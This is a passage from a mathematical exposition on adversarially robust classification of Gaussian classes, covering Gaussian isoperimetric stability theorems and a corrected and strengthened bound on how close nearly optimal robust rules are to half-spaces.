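Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s)

among unaltered inputs, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula holds for any class shares, but it is crude. In the running example s = 0.5, and a disagreement of 5.9% becomes a limit of 14%.

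When the shift points along the line between the means, as it does for a Euclidean attacker and Σ = I, we can get a better limit by directly maximising the probability of D among unaltered inputs for a given η. In the running example, the limits are 0.8% for η = 0.1 points and 3.9% for η = 1 point. For η = 1 point, the worst set consists of a narrow band around 0 and everything beyond 3.9 on either side. It includes the far regions because the attacker's shift moves inputs towards the centre, leaving so few far out that changing their labels adds little error in the contracted problem. The threshold at 0.32 disagrees with the best one on only 1.8% of unaltered inputs.

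For non-Gaussian classes, a conversion may be impossible. In Frank's example with the middle stretch, the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 contains 2% of the data, but an optimal attack moves every input out of it. Best rules can therefore disagree on 2% of real inputs without disagreeing on any attacked ones.

### What a nearly best rule can look like

A rule can be close to the best half-space in probability but have a different shape, like the earlier rule with a second region above 5. Mislabelling only the point x = 6 in the running example gives an η of about 0.01 points, so a nearly best rule can make many isolated errors like this where data are rare.

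Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the regions that an exactly optimal robust rule and the Bayes rule assign to the same class. If the Bayes boundary is smooth and the densities cross there at a positive rate, then within any bounded part of the space every point of either region lies within a constant times ε of the other. If the boundary has corners, the distance can grow like √ε. Neither bound extends to nearly best rules, because the island at x = 6 is 6 units from the Bayes region for the class it is assigned to.

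The inequality also applies without an attacker. When ε = 0, the contracted problem is the original one, so every rule with nearly the smallest standard risk is close to Fisher's linear discriminant. An attacker affects the bound only by reducing r, which loosens it. In the running example, for an excess of 1 point, the bound on disagreement is 3.4% without an attack, where r = 2, and 5.9% in the contracted problem with ε = 0.5.

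The inequality omits the extra errors caused by attacks other than the constant shift. The 2025 paper by Frank gives an exact version in which, for any two classes, η equals the excess standard risk under an optimal attack plus the extra errors the attacker can cause by adapting to the particular rule. The inequality keeps only the first term. When the threshold rule mislabels the single point x = 1, the first term is zero, and the entire increase of 12.1 points comes from the second.

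The second part rules out some shapes that standard risk would permit. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* shows that the share of inputs an attacker can move across a label change is at most twice the gap between the rule's robust risk and the smallest standard risk. In the running example, that share is at most 10.8% for any rule with η = 1 point, compared with 6.1% for the best threshold. A rule with mislabelled points scattered densely through the data therefore can't be nearly best under attack, even though it can have the smallest possible standard risk.

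### Densities other than the Gaussian

If the classes are equally common, the argument does not need Gaussian densities. Suppose both classes have the same density around their own means, which depends only on distance from the mean and decreases with it. Suppose also that the attacker can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, where ε is less than the length of μ. The shift by ε along μ still gives a valid lower bound. In the contracted problem, each point's more likely label is that of the nearer mean, so the Bayes rule is again the half-space on which μᵀx is positive. No attack increases this half-space's error more than the shift does, so it is the best robust rule. The inequality for η also holds, with the new densities in place of g₊ and g₋.

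The same reasoning applies to densities with elliptical contours of shape Σ and any closed, convex, symmetric perturbation set that doesn't contain μ. One computes z and w as for Gaussian classes. The only change is that Φ, in the formula for the smallest risk, becomes the distribution function of the new density along one standardised direction.

How close a nearly best rule must be to the best half-space depends on the noise density. Suppose the noise in the running example follows a Cauchy distribution, which has the density 1/(π₀(1 + x²)) around each mean, where π₀ = 3.14… is the circle constant. Its heavy tails make very large values common. The threshold at 0 is still the best rule, with a robust risk of 18.7%. But the two classes are almost equally likely at points far from both means, so near ties occur in the tails as well as at the boundary. An excess risk of 1 point allows about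 9% disagreement in the contracted problem. For example, a rule that matches the threshold except that it assigns −1 to every x above 20 disagrees with it on 1.6% of unaltered inputs, and its robust risk is only 0.2 points higher. In the earlier Gaussian example, switching the labels above 5 raised the risk more and affected far fewer inputs.

The noise density must also strictly decrease away from the mean. If the noise is instead spread evenly over an interval reaching 3 units to either side of the mean, all thresholds from −1.5 to 1.5 tie at a robust risk of 25%, and two of them can disagree on more than 40% of unaltered inputs. A linear rule is still best, but we can no longer tell from a small η which of the tied linear rules a classifier resembles.

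Equal class shares also matter, because with unequal shares the boundary of the contracted Bayes rule lies where one density is a fixed multiple of the other. This boundary is a hyperplane for Gaussian densities with a common covariance, but it can be curved for heavy-tailed densities, and the best rule may then be nonlinear.

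## What Gaussian geometry says about sets that are almost half-spaces

The one published theorem on near-optimal robust rules relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the result that among sets of equal Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when enlarged. Applying it to rules that are only near-optimal also requires knowing what a set looks like if it gains slightly more than a half-space does. Several groups of mathematicians answered that question between 2011 and 2016.

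### The inequality in two forms

In ordinary space, a ball has the smallest surface area of any body with the same volume. Among sets with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces have the smallest Gaussian surface area. Let γ(A) be the probability that a standard normal vector falls in a set A, and let a be the number for which Φ(a) = γ(A). The half-space of points whose first coordinate is below a then has the same probability as A. Let A_ε be the set of points within Euclidean distance ε of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality has two forms.

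- *Enlargement form:* γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε) for every ε > 0.
- *Boundary form:* the boundary measure of A is at least φ(a).

The boundary measure is the rate at which γ(A_ε) starts to grow as ε rises from zero. If the boundary is smooth, this rate is the integral of the Gaussian density over the boundary. Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975) proved the inequality independently, according to Latała's survey *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*.

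The boundary and enlargement forms imply each other. Let u(ε) = Φ⁻¹(γ(A_ε)) be the position of the half-space with the same probability as A_ε. By the boundary form, u grows at a rate of at least 1, so u(ε) ≥ a + ε, which is the enlargement form. Subtracting γ(A) = Φ(a) from both sides of the enlargement form, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the boundary form.

When Σ = I, perturbations are measured in the Euclidean norm, and the mean of class −1 is the origin, setting A = S₊ makes γ(A_ε) the rule's robust error on that class.

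The next table compares five sets of probability 1/2. The slab consists of all points whose first coordinate lies within 0.674 of zero.

| Set of probability 1/2 | Boundary measure | Probability after enlargement by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.399 | 69.1% |
| Disc in the plane, radius 1.18 | 0.589 | 75.5% |
| Ball in 10,000 dimensions, radius 100 | 0.564 | 76.0% |
| Central slab | 0.636 | 76.0% |
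| Everything outside the slab | 0.636 | 86.1% |

The slab and its complement share a boundary but grow by different amounts, because the slab expands outwards, where the density falls, while its complement expands inwards, where the density rises. So the boundary measure alone does not determine how much a set gains from a finite enlargement. This is one reason the finite-radius results below took extra work.

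The number of dimensions appears in neither form of the inequality. A proof that Bobkov published in 1997 explains why. Let I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) be the least boundary measure for probability p. Bobkov showed that every smooth function f with values between 0 and 1 satisfies

I(mean of f) ≤ mean of √(I(f)² + |∇f|²).

When f approaches a function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, I(f) goes to 0 and the right-hand side becomes the boundary measure of A. Bobkov first checked a version of this inequality for a single coin toss. If it holds for two independent quantities, it also holds for the pair with the same constant, so it extends to any number of tosses. Suitably scaled sums of many tosses approach a Gaussian distribution by the central limit theorem, and this gives the result in every dimension.

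### Only half-spaces attain equality

Proving that no other set does as well as a half-space took about 25 years longer. Ehrhard proved it for sufficiently regular sets in the 1980s, and Carlen and Kerce proved it for all measurable sets in 2001, up to differences of probability zero.

*Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (Mossel and Neeman, 2015) explains why a set A with no excess boundary measure must be a half-space. The argument shrinks a point x towards the origin and adds Gaussian noise, giving e⁻ᵗx + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ)·y with y standard normal. The function h_t(x) is Φ⁻¹ of the probability that this noisy point lands in A. If A is a half-space, h_t is linear in x for every t. Carlen and Kerce showed that the excess boundary measure of A is at least a weighted average, over all x and t, of the squared second derivatives of h_t. If A has no excess, h_t is therefore linear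 at every noise level, and letting the noise go to zero shows that A is a half-space.

### Measuring how far a set is from optimal

Extending this to sets that are almost optimal requires two quantities. The *isoperimetric deficit* of A is its boundary measure minus φ(a). The *asymmetry* of A is the probability of the symmetric difference between A and the closest half-space of equal probability. For the slab, the deficit is 0.636 − 0.399 = 0.237. Its asymmetry is 1/2, because every half-space through the origin contains exactly half of the slab. This is the largest asymmetry a set of probability 1/2 can have.

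A stability theorem bounds the asymmetry by some function of the deficit. We can see what kind of function to expect by bending the boundary of a half-space slightly. In the plane, let A be the set of points with x₁ < k·g(x₂), where k is small and g has mean zero under the Gaussian distribution. Bending makes the boundary longer, but it also moves the boundary away from x₁ = 0 to places where the density is lower. To second order in k,

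deficit ≈ 0.2k² · (mean of g′² − mean of g²).

By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the mean of g′² is at least the mean of g², with equality only when g is linear. A linear g only tilts the half-space, so any g that bends the boundary produces a positive deficit. If g(x₂) = x₂² − 1, the boundary is a parabola, the deficit is about 0.4k² and the asymmetry is about 0.39k. With k = 0.05, the set has a deficit of only 0.001 but differs from the nearest half-space on a region of probability 1.9%. Because the asymmetry in this example is proportional to the square root of the deficit, no general upper bound on asymmetry can shrink faster than that square root.

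### The race to a sharp theorem

Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli obtained this square-root rate in 2011 by using repeated reflections to reduce the problem to highly symmetric sets. The resulting bound has a constant that depends on the dimension, and their method doesn't give its numerical value. Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin (2014), in *Sharp dimension free quantitative estimates for the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, note that the reflection argument makes this constant grow at least exponentially with the number of dimensions. The bound is therefore too weak to be useful for data with thousands of features.

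Mossel and Neeman were the first to remove the dependence on dimension, by making Carlen and Kerce's argument quantitative. They show that if the deficit is small, h_t is close to linear at some moderate noise level, and that one can undo the noise without losing too much. But their bound on the asymmetry shrinks only like 1/√log(1/deficit), so to halve the bound, the deficit must fall to its fourth power, for example from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸.

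Their second paper, *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (Mossel and Neeman, 2015), replaced the logarithm with a power for sets of probability 1/2. It concerns random noise instead of a worst-case attack. The noise stability of a set is the probability that two correlated normal vectors both fall in it. Borell had proved that half-spaces are the most stable sets of a given probability, and the boundary form of the isoperimetric inequality follows as the correlation tends to 1. Mossel and Neeman proved that only half-spaces have optimal noise stability and that nearly optimal sets are close to half-spaces. They needed bounds that do not depend on the dimension, partly for the theory of voting, where each voter adds a dimension. They conjectured that a dimension-free bound could also have the square-root rate. Both papers circulated before they appeared in journals in 2015, so some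 of the improvements have earlier dates.

Eldan (2013), in *A two-sided estimate for the Gaussian noise stability deficit*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor, using a random process that gradually reveals a Gaussian vector. He also introduced another way to measure distance from a half-space, based on the barycentre of A, which is the integral of x over A, weighted by the Gaussian density. Among sets of the same probability, half-spaces have the barycentre furthest from the origin, at distance φ(a). Eldan's measure is how far A's barycentre falls short of that distance. It is easier to compute than the asymmetry because it needs no search over half-spaces.

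Barchiesi and colleagues then proved the full conjecture, with explicit constants:

- barycentre shortfall ≤ 75.4 · (1 + a²) · deficit,
- asymmetry² ≤ 302 · (1 + a²) · exp(−a²/2) · deficit.

Their boundary measure is √(2π) times the one used here, so the constants above differ from theirs by that factor.

| Result | Bound for a set with a small deficit | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Carlen and Kerce | asymmetry is 0 if the deficit is 0 | none needed |
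| Cianchi and colleagues | asymmetry ≤ C · √deficit | depends on the dimension, no known value |
| Mossel and Neeman, first paper | asymmetry ≤ C / √log(1/deficit) | free of the dimension |
| Mossel and Neeman, second paper, probability 1/2 only | asymmetry ≤ C · deficit^(1/4 − τ) for any τ > 0 | free of the dimension, depends on τ |
| Eldan | asymmetry² / log(1/asymmetry) ≤ C · deficit | free of the dimension, no stated value |
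| Barchiesi and colleagues | asymmetry² ≤ C · deficit | free of the dimension, explicit |

The explicit constant is far from the best one. For a set of probability 1/2, the theorem guarantees that asymmetry² is at most 302 times the deficit. The ratio of asymmetry² to the deficit is 1.06 for the slab and about 0.37 for the parabola, so the best constant is between 1.06 and 302. The published constant guarantees an asymmetry below 1% only if the boundary measure exceeds that of a half-space by less than one part in a million.

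For rare sets, the isoperimetric inequality distinguishes half-spaces from other shapes less sharply. This matters for accurate classifiers because their error regions are rare sets. A set made of two equal tails, one on each side of zero, has 59% more boundary than a half-line of the same probability when that probability is 1/2, but only 8.5% more when it is 1%. Enlarging the 1% sets by 0.5 raises the half-line's probability to 3.4% and that of the two tails to 3.8%, although half of the two-tailed set lies on the opposite side of zero from the half-line. Barchiesi and colleagues use the same pair of sets to show that the factor 1 + a² in the barycentre bound is necessary.

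The theorem also limits how much the boundary can turn. The squared difference between A's outward unit normal and one fixed direction, integrated over the boundary with the Gaussian density as weight, is at most (2 + 151(1 + a²)) times the deficit. A set with a small deficit therefore has a nearly flat boundary, apart from pieces that carry little weight.

### Why a nearly least boundary has to be flat

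To prove their theorem, Barchiesi and colleagues minimise the sum of a set's boundary measure and a small multiple of the squared length of its barycentre, among sets of a given probability. Half-spaces have the longest barycentre, so the added term penalises them most. If half-spaces still minimise the sum, every other set must have enough extra boundary to offset its shorter barycentre, which gives a lower bound on the deficit.

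It remains to show that only half-spaces win when the multiple is small.

1. A best set A exists, and its boundary is smooth except on a part too small to matter. No small deformation that preserves the probability of A can lower the sum.
2. Choose coordinates so that the barycentre of A lies on the last axis, and slide the boundary slightly in the direction of another axis. Since the barycentre has no component in that direction, the slide leaves the probability unchanged to first order, and a small correction takes care of the second order.
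3. The second derivative of the sum along this slide is negative unless the boundary has no part that faces in the direction of the slide. A negative value would contradict step 1. The boundary must therefore consist of flat pieces perpendicular to the last axis.
4. If there were two or more such pieces, one could push some outwards and others inwards while keeping the probability fixed, and this would lower the sum too. So there is only one piece, and A is a half-space.

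Mathematicians call the second-order condition in step 3 the second variation. The same calculation works separately for each sideways direction, and the size of the allowed multiple depends only on a, so the result does not depend on the dimension.

### From the boundary to an attack of finite size

An attacker moves inputs by a fixed distance, so a theorem about classifiers needs the enlargement form. This form is hard to derive by adding up the excess boundary measure of A_t for every t from 0 to ε, because A_t may become a half-space long before t reaches ε.

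For example, the half-line of all points below 0.253 has probability 60%. Cutting many tiny, evenly spread holes in it to remove a sixth of that probability leaves a set with probability 1/2 and an asymmetry of about 17%. Once the enlargement exceeds the size of the holes, it fills them completely and the asymmetry drops to zero, so the set no longer has any excess boundary for a stability theorem to use. But filling the holes has already added a lot of probability. After an enlargement by 0.5, the set has probability 77.4%, compared with 69.1% for a half-line that started with probability 1/2.

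Carlen and Maggi (2015), in *Stability for the Brunn-Minkowski and Riesz rearrangement inequalities*, turned this observation into a proof. Either the asymmetry persists for a while as the set grows, or the set gains a lot of probability early. Balancing these two cases gave them a bound on the fourth power of the asymmetry. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, but its constant is above a billion for sets of probability 1/2. They measured excess growth by the largest gap at any radius up to a limit, rather than the gap at the attacker's radius, because the gap can shrink as the radius grows. For the slab, the gap to the half-space is 6.8 percentage points at ε = 0.5 but 1.5 points at ε = 2, since both enlargements approach probability 1.

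Measured as a distance, the slab's lead over the half-space grows with ε. At ε = 0.5, the enlarged slab has the same probability as a half-space whose boundary has moved outward by 0.71, which is 0.21 more than ε. The lead is 0.32 at ε = 1 and 0.43 at ε = 2. For any set A, applying the isoperimetric inequality to its enlargement A_t shows that this lead never decreases as ε grows.

Barchiesi and Julin (2016), in *Robustness of the Gaussian concentration inequality and the Brunn-Minkowski inequality*, used this property to get a bound at a single radius with the square instead of the fourth power. Their Theorem 1 holds for every set A in two or more dimensions and every ε > 0:

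γ(A_ε) − Φ(a + ε) ≥ c · exp(a² − (|a| + ε + 4)²/2) · ε · asymmetry².

The exponent 2 is the best possible, because the result becomes the boundary version as ε shrinks to zero, and the parabola shows that no better exponent is possible there. The constant c does not depend on the dimension.

The proof needs one new lemma. Suppose part of A lies outside a half-space H with the same probability as A. The lemma shows that, for ε up to 1, the part of A_ε outside the enlarged half-space H_ε has at least exp(−max(a, 0))/5 times the probability of the part of A outside H. To prove this, we leave the points of A that are already outside H_ε where they are. We move the remaining points of A outside H a distance ε directly away from H, which puts them outside H_ε but keeps them inside A_ε. The move changes the Gaussian density by a limited factor, which accounts for the loss in probability.

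For ε up to 1 there are two cases. If the gap stays small at every radius up to ε, then A_t has nearly the same probability as H_t throughout. By the lemma, part of A_t still lies outside H_t, so its asymmetry remains substantial. The boundary theorem then gives excess growth at every t, and adding up this growth over t gives the bound. If the gap is already large at some smaller radius, as with the perforated half-line, it stays large up to ε. The argument for this second case also extends the result from ε = 1 to larger radii.

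Barchiesi and Julin state that the theorem holds with c = 1/(96,000√(2π)), or about 4 · 10⁻⁶, and that this value is not optimal. The exponential factor weakens the bound further. For the slab with ε = 0.5, the bound guarantees a gap of 2 · 10⁻¹¹, while the actual gap is 0.068, about three billion times larger. For a set of probability 1/2 and this ε, the theorem gives information about the asymmetry only if the measured gap is below 2 · 10⁻¹¹. The best dependence on a and ε is unknown. The theorem establishes that excess growth controls the square of the asymmetry in every dimension, but its constants are far too small to certify that a particular set is close to a half-space.

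### What changes when the features are not Gaussian

The theorem of Barchiesi and colleagues is still the standard tool ten years later. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) lists it among the ingredients for testing whether an unknown set is a half-space. In *Dimension-Free Isoperimetry Near Gaussian Contact Points* (October 2026), Yu applies it to data with independent, non-Gaussian features. Yu's paper shows how far the optimality of flat boundaries carries over to other distributions, but it does not sharpen the Gaussian result.

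Suppose every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that inputs fill a cube, and count only the part of a set's boundary inside the cube. Cutting the cube at a fixed value of one feature gives a set whose boundary has measure 1, whatever the set's probability. Barthe had shown that no set of probability 1/2 has less boundary, in any number of dimensions. Yu extends this to all probabilities between 0.4856 and 0.5144, and shows that in this range only cuts along a single feature give the least boundary. Whether one such interval could work in every dimension had been an open problem.

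The proof maps each feature to a standard normal variable. A set whose boundary in the cube is nearly minimal then has a nearly minimal Gaussian boundary, so it is close to a half-space by the theorem of Barchiesi and colleagues. Yu then shows that the boundary of this half-space must be nearly perpendicular to one of the axes. A separate argument proves that no set close to a single-feature cut has a smaller boundary than the cut itself.

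The cube differs from the Gaussian case in two ways that matter for choosing a rule. First, the boundary measure of a flat cut depends on its direction, whereas all Gaussian half-spaces of equal probability have the same boundary measure. Second, a flat cut is no longer best for rare sets. A quarter disc in one corner of two features, with the other features left free, has boundary measure √(πv) at probability v. This is less than 1, the boundary measure of a cut at a fixed value of one feature, whenever v is less than 1/π, or about 32%. At a probability of 20%, for instance, it is 0.79, so a very weak attacker enlarges this curved error region less than one of equal probability cut off at a fixed value of a feature.

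Ohta and Mai (2019), in *Quantitative estimates for the Bakry–Ledoux isoperimetric inequality*, study another family, which includes densities whose logarithm curves downwards at least as strongly as a standard normal's in every direction. Gaussian half-spaces still set the lower limit on boundary measure for these densities. Ohta and Mai bound how far a set that nearly reaches this limit can be from a comparison set. The comparison set contains the points where a "guiding function" built from the original set is below (or above) a threshold, but this function need not be linear.

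## The published theorem on nearly best rules, and how to strengthen it

Dobriban and colleagues were the first to apply stability theorems for the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to classifiers. Their Theorem 4.3 holds once its constant is corrected, but it compares a rule with the smallest standard risk, which no rule can achieve under attack. A later stability theorem by Barchiesi and Julin lets us use the smallest robust risk instead.

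### The theorem

Each input is a single number x, distributed as N(μ, 1) in class +1 and N(−μ, 1) in class −1, with μ > 0. The attacker can move x by up to ε. The decision regions S₊ and S₋ must be unions of intervals, each wider than 2ε, and all their finite endpoints must lie between −M and M.

Let d₊ be the probability, under class +1, of the symmetric difference between S₋ and the nearest half-line. Since S₋ contains the inputs of class +1 that the rule mislabels, d₊ measures how far this error region is from a half-line. Let d₋ be the same quantity for S₊ under class −1. The theorem states that

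robust risk ≥ smallest standard risk + c · τ · (π · d₊² + (1 − π) · d₋²),

where τ = ε · exp(−(M + μ)ε − ε²/2) and c is a positive constant that is the same for all problems. If a rule's robust risk is close to the smallest standard risk, d₊ and d₋ must therefore be small.

### The proof

1. *Enlarging a region adds a strip at every endpoint.* Take an endpoint of S₋ at distance b from the mean of class +1. The attacker adds a strip of width ε next to it. No point of the strip is further than b + ε from the mean, so the density there is at least φ(b) · exp(−bε − ε²/2). Since b is at most M + μ, the strip has probability at least τ · φ(b).
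2. *The strips add up.* Two neighbouring pieces of S₋ are more than 2ε apart, because the interval of S₊ between them is wider than that. Their strips therefore do not overlap. On a line, the boundary measure of a region is the sum of the densities at its endpoints. Writing β₊ for the boundary measure of S₋ under class +1 and β₋ for that of S₊ under class −1, we get

   robust risk ≥ standard risk + τ · (π · β₊ + (1 − π) · β₋).

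3. *The boundary measure splits in two.* It equals the boundary measure of a half-line of the same probability plus the isoperimetric deficit.
4. *The deficit limits the distance from a half-line.* Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli had proved in *On the isoperimetric deficit in Gauss space* (2011) that the deficit is at least a constant times the square of this distance.
5. *Two simplifications give the theorem.* The proof drops the half-line's share of the boundary measure and replaces the rule's standard risk with the smallest standard risk.

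Step 4 needs a small repair because it assumes a universal constant, while the constant in the theorem of Cianchi and colleagues depends on the probability of the set. The later bound by Barchiesi and colleagues fixes this. Its factor (1 + a²) · exp(−a²/2) is never larger than 1.22, so the squared distance is at most 366 times the deficit for a set of any probability. This gives c = 1/366, or about 0.0027.

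### What the theorem leaves out

The first two steps cause the restriction to one dimension, since the stability theorem holds in every dimension. Around a curved boundary, the added strip can overlap itself, so its probability may be much less than ε times the boundary measure. Projecting the data onto the line between the means works for finding the best rule, but it does not remove the restriction, because the decision regions of an arbitrary rule also depend on the other features.

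The condition on interval width excludes some of the least robust rules. In the running example, with means at ±2 and ε = 0.5, mislabelling the single point x = 1 nearly triples the robust risk, but the theorem does not apply to the resulting rule because one of its intervals has width zero. At one point, the proof requires only that the gaps between intervals exceed ε, which would let the strips overlap. The condition in the theorem is correct. The journal version by Dobriban and colleagues has the same discrepancy.

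The bound on the endpoints matters because M appears in an exponent. In the running example, τ is 0.098 when M = 1. If the rule also outputs −1 for every x above 5, M rises to 5 and τ falls to 0.013. The added endpoint weakens the bound for the whole rule by a factor of seven, although it changes the label of very few inputs.

The square in the theorem is also weaker than it needs to be on a line. The general theorem has a square because boundaries in the plane can bend, but on a line a region can differ from a half-line only by having another endpoint. According to De Castro (2010), in *Quantitative Isoperimetric Inequalities on the Real Line*, Cianchi and colleagues had already shown that in one dimension the deficit is at least of order

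asymmetry · √log(1/asymmetry).

De Castro showed that, among sets on a line with a given probability and asymmetry, either an interval or the complement of one has the smallest boundary measure. For a set of probability 1/2 and asymmetry 1%, this gives a deficit of at least 0.0144. The square bound with its explicit constant guarantees only 3 · 10⁻⁷.

### The wrong baseline

Even with the best possible constant, the theorem's bound on d₊ and d₋ cannot shrink to zero, because its baseline is the smallest standard risk. For equally common classes and small ε, the robust risk of the best robust rule already exceeds that baseline by about ε · φ(μ).

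In the running example, the smallest standard risk is 2.3% and the smallest robust risk is 6.7%, a difference of 0.044. With M = 1, every interval must be wider than 1, so the theorem covers only thresholds, constant rules and rules with a single middle interval. For all of these, d₊ and d₋ are below 0.023, and with c = 1/366 the last term of the theorem is less than 2 · 10⁻⁷. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the robust risk is at least about 2.3%, although no rule gets below 6.7%. A better stability theorem would not close this gap, because even with the exact deficits in place of a lower bound on them, the last term would be at most about 0.004.

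Keeping the term that the proof drops raises the guaranteed risk for the threshold at 0 from 2.3% to 2.8%, which is still 3.9 points too low. The remaining loss comes from step 1, which assumes the lowest possible density throughout each strip. This loss is smaller for a weak attacker. At ε = 0.05, keeping the term reduces the shortfall from 0.28 to 0.05 points.

The theorem is of little use for well-separated classes, even though the difference between the two baselines shrinks quickly as the classes move apart. With equal class shares and c = 1/366, it can give a limit below 1/2 for both d₊ and d₋ only if μ is at least about 3.6, where the Bayes rule errs on fewer than one input in 5,000. A good rule's error regions are then almost empty, and an almost empty region is close to a half-line whatever its shape, because a half-line that starts far enough out is almost empty too. For any rule,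 d₊ is at most the error rate on class +1, and d₋ is at most the error rate on class −1.

This makes the theorem redundant when the classes are equally common. Since d₊ and d₋ are also at most 1/2, the last term is at most 0.0014 · ε times the rule's standard risk, while the attacker raises the smallest achievable risk by at least 0.79 · ε times its original value. So the theorem with this constant never gives a higher lower bound than the two elementary facts that a rule's robust risk is at least its standard risk and at least the smallest robust risk. Very unequal classes can be an exception, because the best rule is then almost constant and the smallest risks with and without the attacker are nearly equal.

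### A version with the right baseline

To compare a rule with the best robust rule, we need a stability theorem that applies at the attacker's radius. Barchiesi and Julin's theorem applies there, unlike the earlier one by Carlen and Maggi. The inequality below follows from combining Barchiesi and Julin's arguments with those of Dobriban and colleagues, though neither group states it.

The inputs may have any number of features. Assume that Σ = I and that the attacker is Euclidean, with ε less than the length of μ. The regions may be any sets with well-defined probabilities. Let p₊ and p₋ be the rule's error rates on unaltered inputs from classes +1 and −1, and let a₊ = Φ⁻¹(p₊) and a₋ = Φ⁻¹(p₋). Let α₊ be the asymmetry of S₋ under class +1, and α₋ that of S₊ under class −1. Asymmetry compares a region only with half-spaces of equal probability, so on a line α₊ lies between d₊ and 2d₊.

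**Growth of each error region.** Barchiesi and Julin's theorem, applied to S₋ with the mean of class +1 as the origin, gives

P₊(enlargement of S₋) ≥ Φ(a₊ + ε) + k(a₊) · α₊²,

where k(a) = 4 · 10⁻⁶ · ε · exp(a² − (|a| + ε + 4)²/2). The same holds for S₊ under class −1, with a₋ and α₋.

**Comparison with the best linear rule.** Define

L = π · Φ(a₊ + ε) + (1 − π) · Φ(a₋ + ε).

L is the robust risk computed after replacing S₋ and S₊ with half-spaces perpendicular to μ that have the same error rates p₊ and p₋. Trimming any overlap between these half-spaces gives a linear rule with robust risk at most L, by the Neyman–Pearson step in Dobriban and colleagues' proof for the best rule. So L is at least the smallest robust risk.

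**Result.** Adding up the growth of the two error regions and subtracting the smallest robust risk gives

η ≥ (L − smallest robust risk) + π · k(a₊) · α₊² + (1 − π) · k(a₋) · α₋².

All the terms on the right are non-negative, and the number of features does not appear. As η goes to zero, L must approach its minimum, so the error rates approach those of the best rule and k stays bounded away from zero. Both asymmetries must then go to zero at least as fast as √η. This is the conclusion one would want from Theorem 4.3, without its assumptions of intervals, bounded endpoints and a small ε.

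The bracket matters because asymmetry doesn't show when a linear rule points in the wrong direction. Suppose the running example has a second, uninformative feature, and a linear rule's boundary is tilted by 20 degrees. Both of its regions are half-spaces, so α₊ and α₋ are zero. Its robust risk is 8.4%, and the whole excess of 1.7 points appears in the bracket. For a nonlinear rule, the bracket measures the excess risk from its error rates compared with the best linear rule, and the other terms measure the excess risk from the shapes of its regions.

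Barchiesi and Julin assume at least two dimensions. To apply their theorem on a line, we can add an uninformative second feature, which turns each region into a set of parallel stripes. The half-plane nearest to the stripes may be tilted, so the asymmetry can be smaller in the plane than on the line. But flipping the sign of the second feature leaves the stripes unchanged, so they are equally close to the tilted half-plane and to its reflection. These two half-planes are therefore close to each other, and the untilted one lies between them. It follows that the asymmetry on the line is at most three times that in the plane, so the inequality holds on the line with k divided by 9.

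The same proof covers other covariance matrices if the perturbation set has the same shape as the contours of the Gaussian density, because rescaling the features then turns both into balls. For other attacks, such as changes bounded in the maximum norm, enlargement is not Euclidean, so the isoperimetric inequality does not apply in this form.

### Comparing it with the density bound

The new inequality has the right form, but its constants are too small for practical use. Near the best threshold in the running example, a₊ is −2 and k is about 8 · 10⁻¹⁴. De Castro proves a general limit for sets on a line, which implies that an error region of probability 2.3% has an asymmetry of at most 4.6%. The inequality can rule out even this maximum asymmetry only if η is below about 10⁻¹⁶.

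An example shows how much of this weakness comes from the constant. Suppose the errors on class +1 form two equal tails with a total probability of 2.3%. Enlarging each tail by 0.5 produces 0.9 percentage points more error than enlarging a half-line of the same total probability by 0.5. The stability term guarantees a difference of only 4 · 10⁻¹⁷.

The density bound from the contracted problem gives useful limits instead, as the last row of the table shows.

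| | Theorem 4.3 | Version with the right baseline | Density bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | one | any | any |
| Decision regions | intervals wider than 2ε, finite endpoints within M | any | any |
| Common covariance | Σ = I | Σ = I | any |
| Attacker | Euclidean | Euclidean | any closed, convex, symmetric set |
| Baseline | smallest standard risk | smallest robust risk | smallest robust risk |
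| What it limits | distance of each region from a half-line | asymmetry of each region | disagreement with the best half-space |
| Inputs used to measure it | unaltered | unaltered | shifted by the attacker |
| Limit in the running example at η = 1 point | none | none | 5.9% |

The density bound is the right one for deciding whether a particular classifier is close to linear. It also identifies the half-space that the classifier must resemble, whereas the asymmetries compare each region with its own nearest half-space.

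The isoperimetric approach has two advantages in principle. It treats the two error regions separately, and it measures them on unaltered inputs, so we don't need to convert probabilities from the contracted problem.

A third advantage, already useful in practice, is that the inequality in step 2 of the proof penalises a rule for every piece of boundary it has, while the density bound depends only on which inputs get a different label. In the running example with ε = 0.05, suppose a rule outputs −1 below 0 and also on a stripe of width 0.11 centred at x = 2, in the middle of class +1. Its true excess robust risk is 4.2 points.

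- The density bound gives η ≥ 2.2 points. It counts the inputs inside the stripe but not those that the attacker can push into it.
- Step 2 gives a robust risk of at least 6.3%. The smallest robust risk is 2.6%, so η ≥ 3.8 points.
- Theorem 4.3 guarantees a robust risk only 10⁻⁷ above the smallest standard risk of 2.3%.

So for a rule on a single feature with known endpoints, the inequality halfway through the proof is much more informative than the theorem. One could also calculate the robust risk of such a rule exactly, but the inequality shows where the extra risk comes from. Two new endpoints near the centre of a class add about 2ετ₀ times the density there times the share of the class to the robust risk, where τ₀ = τ/ε is close to 1 for a weak attacker. The inputs that the stripe itself mislabels add further risk.

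The two routes also differ when the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose the noise around each mean has the heavy-tailed density 1/(2(1 + |x|)²). A half-line with probability p below 1/2 has boundary measure 2p², while two equal tails with the same total probability have half that, p². A half-line is then no longer the error region that grows least under a weak attack, so replacing each region with a half-line can increase the error under attack.

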